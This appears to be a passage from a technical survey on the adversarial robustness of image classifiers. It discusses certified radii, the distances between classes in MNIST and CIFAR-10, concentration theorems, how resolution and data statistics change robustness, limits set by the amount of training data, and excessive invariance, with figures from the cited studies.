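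A small rotation can change an image by a large amount in both norms. Rotating an image by 4 degrees moves the middle of each side by about one pixel. If the left half of the image is black and the right half white, the l2 size of this change is about 6, because pixels along the boundary between the halves change a great deal. The l2 radius of 36/255 would cover a rotation of this image by only about 0.09 degrees. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that norm-limited perturbations are only a small portion of the possible attacks.

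A fixed l2 radius also covers a smaller uniform change per pixel on larger images. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a radius of 36/255 guarantees robustness to a uniform change of only about 0.09 brightness steps.

### Why random noise is a poor test

Large random changes can leave a prediction intact even when a tiny adversarial change would alter it. If the decision boundary near an image is flat, only the part of a perturbation that points towards the boundary matters. In *n* dimensions, that part is typically about 1/√*n* of a random perturbation's length. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so random noise would have to be about 55 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to cross the boundary often.

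Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random perturbations on networks that each distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair of classes, a gradient-based attack fooled the network on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image the attack had fooled. With perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 changed the prediction for 2.6% of these images. At ten times the length, this rose to 40.6%. For a ResNet50 on the much larger ImageNet images, it was 2.5% at ten times the length.

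Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of a random perturbation crossing a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially as the dimension increases. Even a small gap between the data and the boundary is therefore enough for random tests to miss a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations.

### Distances between classes in the images

The raw images limit how large a certified radius can be, since two images from different classes can't both have a radius above half the distance between them. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in the l-infinity norm on four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

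| Dataset | Attack limit | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Half of the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The attack limit is less than half the distance between classes on every dataset, once a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Overlap between classes therefore can't explain why networks fail at these limits.

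Yang and colleagues also proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever images of different classes are at least 2*r* apart. For each class *i*, it computes

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest image of class } i}{r}$$

and chooses the class with the lowest value. An image of class *y* has a value of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the image by less than *r* changes each value by less than 1, so the correct class stays lowest. This is the margin argument in its ideal form, with an output margin of 2, a Lipschitz constant of 1/*r* and an l-infinity radius of exactly *r*.

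The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could belong to each class, but a real classifier has only the training images. The measured distances do not rule out a CIFAR-10 test image that is 0.22 from the nearest training image of a wrong class and 0.4 from the nearest one of its own class. The rule would misclassify such an image.

A restricted family of classifiers may not contain a robust one, even when the data is fully known. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with small square images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. With 25 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.02, the closest images of different classes are about 2.8 apart in l2 distance, so an ideal classifier could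 withstand changes of up to about 1.4. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by using the brightness shift, so a change of 0.1 fools it.

Training also falls short of the ideal. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031, Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training gave 93.5% accuracy under PGD on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. TRADES reached 48.6% on the test images, and adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised this to 52.3%. The PGD attack used only ten steps, so the true accuracies may be lower.

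Adversarial training and TRADES both made the network much less sensitive to small changes in its input. Yang and colleagues estimated the steepest change in the output near each test image, and the average was 426 for ordinary training, 26 for adversarial training and 13 for TRADES. But making a network too smooth can lower its accuracy under attack. For a small MNIST network, strengthening the smoothness penalty in TRADES reduced this average from 7.8 to 2.9 and accuracy under attack from 96.7% to 93.7%.

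### High dimensions and many classes

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) reach a more pessimistic result from a different assumption. They assume that a smooth generator produces each image from a list *z* of *d* random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Smoothness here means that moving *z* by a distance *t* moves the image by at most *Lt*, where *L* is a constant.

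If two classes depend only on whether the first number in *z* is positive, the distance from *z* to the boundary is the absolute value of that number. This distance is below 2 for about 95% of lists, whatever *d* is. The typical length of *z* is about √*d*, which is 10 when *d* is 100 and 100 when *d* is 10,000. The boundary therefore gets closer relative to the length of *z* as *d* grows.

No other way of dividing the lists into two equally common classes keeps more of them away from the boundary. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem about how much probability lies near the edge of a region. For any classifier that gives no class more than half of the images, the share of images within η of a different prediction is at least

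$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

With η = 2*L*, this is 83%.

More classes make the bound tighter, because each class occupies a smaller region with relatively more of its probability near the edge. If *L* = 1 and all classes are equally common, the theorem's limit on the median distance falls slowly, from 0.67 for two classes to 0.36 for ten, 0.25 for 100 and 0.20 for 1,000. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the difference could also come from CIFAR-100 having a tenth as many training images per class.

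For real datasets, the bound is too loose to explain why networks are fragile. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change of at most 10% of a typical image's length can alter any classifier's prediction for a quarter of the images. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, 10% is about 2.8, or 20 times the radius of 36/255. The measured change was only 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the theorem allows classifiers far more robust than either.

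The theorem and Yang and colleagues' proof also make incompatible assumptions about images. The theorem assumes a smooth generator, which can turn a cat gradually into a dog and so produces images arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes that contains no images. Near the boundary, the true class may change along with the prediction, in which case the classifier has made no mistake.

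### Whether images fill the space

Another group of theorems assumes that images are spread widely over all possible pixel values. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest case, in which images are spread perfectly evenly and ten classes are equally common. For at least 94% of inputs, an l2 change of 0.5 can then fool a classifier that has perfect accuracy.

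Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review a more general theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. If a class has a maximum probability density of *U* and the classifier assigns it less than half of the space, the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, or that an l2 change of ε can push into another class, is at least

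$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

An even spread has *U* = 1. If a class occupies only a tiny part of the space, its density there must be very high, and the bound becomes useless. Pal and colleagues proved that this kind of localization is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but it is not sufficient, because two tightly localized classes could still lie side by side.

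To test for localization, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class's box had a volume of about e⁻²⁴⁵⁸, where the whole space has a volume of 1. With that volume, the theorem gives no information until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the distance between a black image and a mid-grey one. The boxes shrank further at higher resolutions.

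These volumes may be too small. The seed dataset has only 300 original images per class, and the researchers added 100 altered copies of each to make the calculation possible. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Still, the volumes would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the theorem to apply at ordinary attack limits.

### Higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether networks become more fragile as images get larger. They prepared three datasets (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures) at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, which varied the dimension while keeping the subject the same. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four training or defence methods, then searched for the smallest successful perturbations.

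The table shows the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. "Average change" is the root mean square change per number that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The l2 sizes follow from the published mean squared errors.

| Dataset | Average change at 64 × 64, in brightness steps | Average change at 400 × 400 | l2 size at 64 × 64 | l2 size at 400 × 400 |
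|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images needed a perturbation with a larger total l2 norm, but a much smaller change per pixel. The per-pixel comparison better reflects what a person sees, because enlarging an image 6.25 times in each direction multiplies the l2 norm of the same visible change by 6.25. The norms in the table grew by much less.

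Concentration theorems can't explain this trend, since the classes became more localized as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Moving the classes apart

Ding and colleagues changed the distances between classes without changing what the images show. On CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes every pixel value away from mid-grey. A saturation level of 2 leaves the image unchanged, and a level of 8 changes pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.17 and 0.83. On MNIST they smoothed the edges of the digits or rounded every pixel to black or white. They trained and tested new networks on each version, using PGD with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

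| Version | Accuracy on unaltered images, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 89.6% |
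| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 83.1% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changed between the original CIFAR-10 and the version at saturation level 16, while accuracy under attack almost doubled. To compare accuracy under attack with the distance between classes, Ding and colleagues calculated each image's average l2 distance to the nearest 10% of images from other classes, then averaged the smallest 10% of those values. Across most versions of the dataset, accuracy under attack was higher when this distance was larger.

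The original MNIST was an exception, because it was more robust than the most lightly smoothed version despite having a slightly smaller distance. For a stricter comparison, Ding and colleagues then reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until their distances matched those of smoothed digits. At a distance of 7.12, accuracy under attack was 91.3% for smoothed digits, 94.6% for original digits and 98.6% for black-and-white digits.

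A likely reason is that a network can undo changes to black-and-white images by rounding. After the contrast reduction, the pixels were about 0.09 or 0.91. A change of 0.3 can't move either value past 0.5, so rounding recovers the original digit exactly. Smoothed digits contain intermediate greys, where a change of 0.3 is harder to undo. The average distance between classes does not reflect this difference.

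The robustness of black-and-white digits doesn't depend on a weak attack either. Ding and colleagues trained a certifiable network on these digits. It had 97.65% accuracy on unaltered digits and a proven error of at most 3.00% under attack. For the original digits, the same method could only prove that the error was at most 37.70%.

The pixel statistics of a dataset can therefore affect a robustness score as much as the training method does. Even changing the brightness curve of CIFAR-10, as a different camera setting might, noticeably altered accuracy under attack. This is another reason not to compare RDI values or accuracies under attack between datasets.

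### The number of training images

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves this with inputs made of *d* numbers. The first *d* − 1 are each 1 or −1, chosen at random, and a fixed rule assigns a class to every pattern of them. The last number is slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

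A classifier that uses only the last number is always right on unperturbed inputs, but a tiny perturbation can remove the class information from that number. A robust classifier must instead rely on the rule that assigns classes to patterns in the other numbers, and that rule can be any assignment. For 50,000 training examples, the proof uses inputs of 23 numbers, so the other 22 can form about 4.2 million patterns. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these. On the rest, a robust classifier is right at most half the time, averaged over all possible rules, so its average robust accuracy can't exceed about 50.6%.

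Any two patterns in this example differ by at least 2 in some coordinate, so the inputs are well separated. Yang and colleagues proved that separation guarantees a robust classifier exists. However, the amount of data needed to find that classifier can grow exponentially with the dimension.

CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on test images. With only the first 16 components, which hold about 72% of the variation, accuracy was about 43%. Much of the useful information is therefore in directions where a small perturbation can overwrite it.

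They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and measured certified accuracy at 36/255. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points, so at that rate a gain of 20 points takes 16 times as many images. The gains must eventually level off, as they did on MNIST, where certified accuracy was already high. Training for longer on the same images helped much less.

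Network capacity was not the main obstacle. A 1-Lipschitz network fit the CIFAR-10 training images with almost perfect certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius, but did far worse on test images. Another 1-Lipschitz architecture reached either 93.2% accuracy on unaltered test images or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss. 1-Lipschitz networks can therefore classify new images well or fit training images robustly, but nobody has yet trained one to classify new images both accurately and robustly.

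Ding and colleagues similarly found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 test images was still rising when they used the full training set, whereas on most MNIST versions it levelled off at about 27,000 images. Tighter output clusters on the training images can't replace the missing data, because the gap between training and test images remains.

### Keeping a prediction that should change

A guaranteed prediction is only desirable while the true class stays the same. A network that keeps its prediction after the true class has changed has excessive invariance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe two definitions of an adversarial example that differ on this case. The first requires the attack to change the prediction, while the second requires the prediction to be wrong for the altered image. The definitions nearly coincide for very small changes, but they can diverge when the certified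 radius is wide.

Suppose a 1 in MNIST is a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel leaves it a 1, but the change has an l2 size of about 6.3. Adding a bar of six black pixels at the top turns it into a 7, and that change has a size of about 2.4. A radius large enough to cover the harmless shift also covers the bar, so a network certified at that radius would have to classify the 7 as a 1.

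The l-infinity norm has a similar problem. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, an attacker can add strokes anywhere at 30% of full ink and fade the existing ones to 70%. Ding and colleagues trained their certified network for changes of this size, and for at least 97% of the black-and-white test digits, its answer provably stays the same under all of them. One such change adds pale grey strokes that complete a 3 into an 8. If a person reads the result as an 8, the network's unchanged answer is wrong but still counts as robust.

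At larger limits, the conflict appears in the dataset itself. The closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so the image halfway between them is within 0.37 of both. At a limit of 0.4, which Khan and colleagues included in their FGSM tests, no classifier can be robust on both images, because it would have to give the halfway image two different labels. Below 0.37, no pair of training images creates this conflict, but the dataset doesn't contain every altered digit that a person could read as something else.

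Certified accuracy always uses the original label, so a network can raise its score by ignoring changes that would make a person choose a different label. People must relabel the altered images to find these errors.
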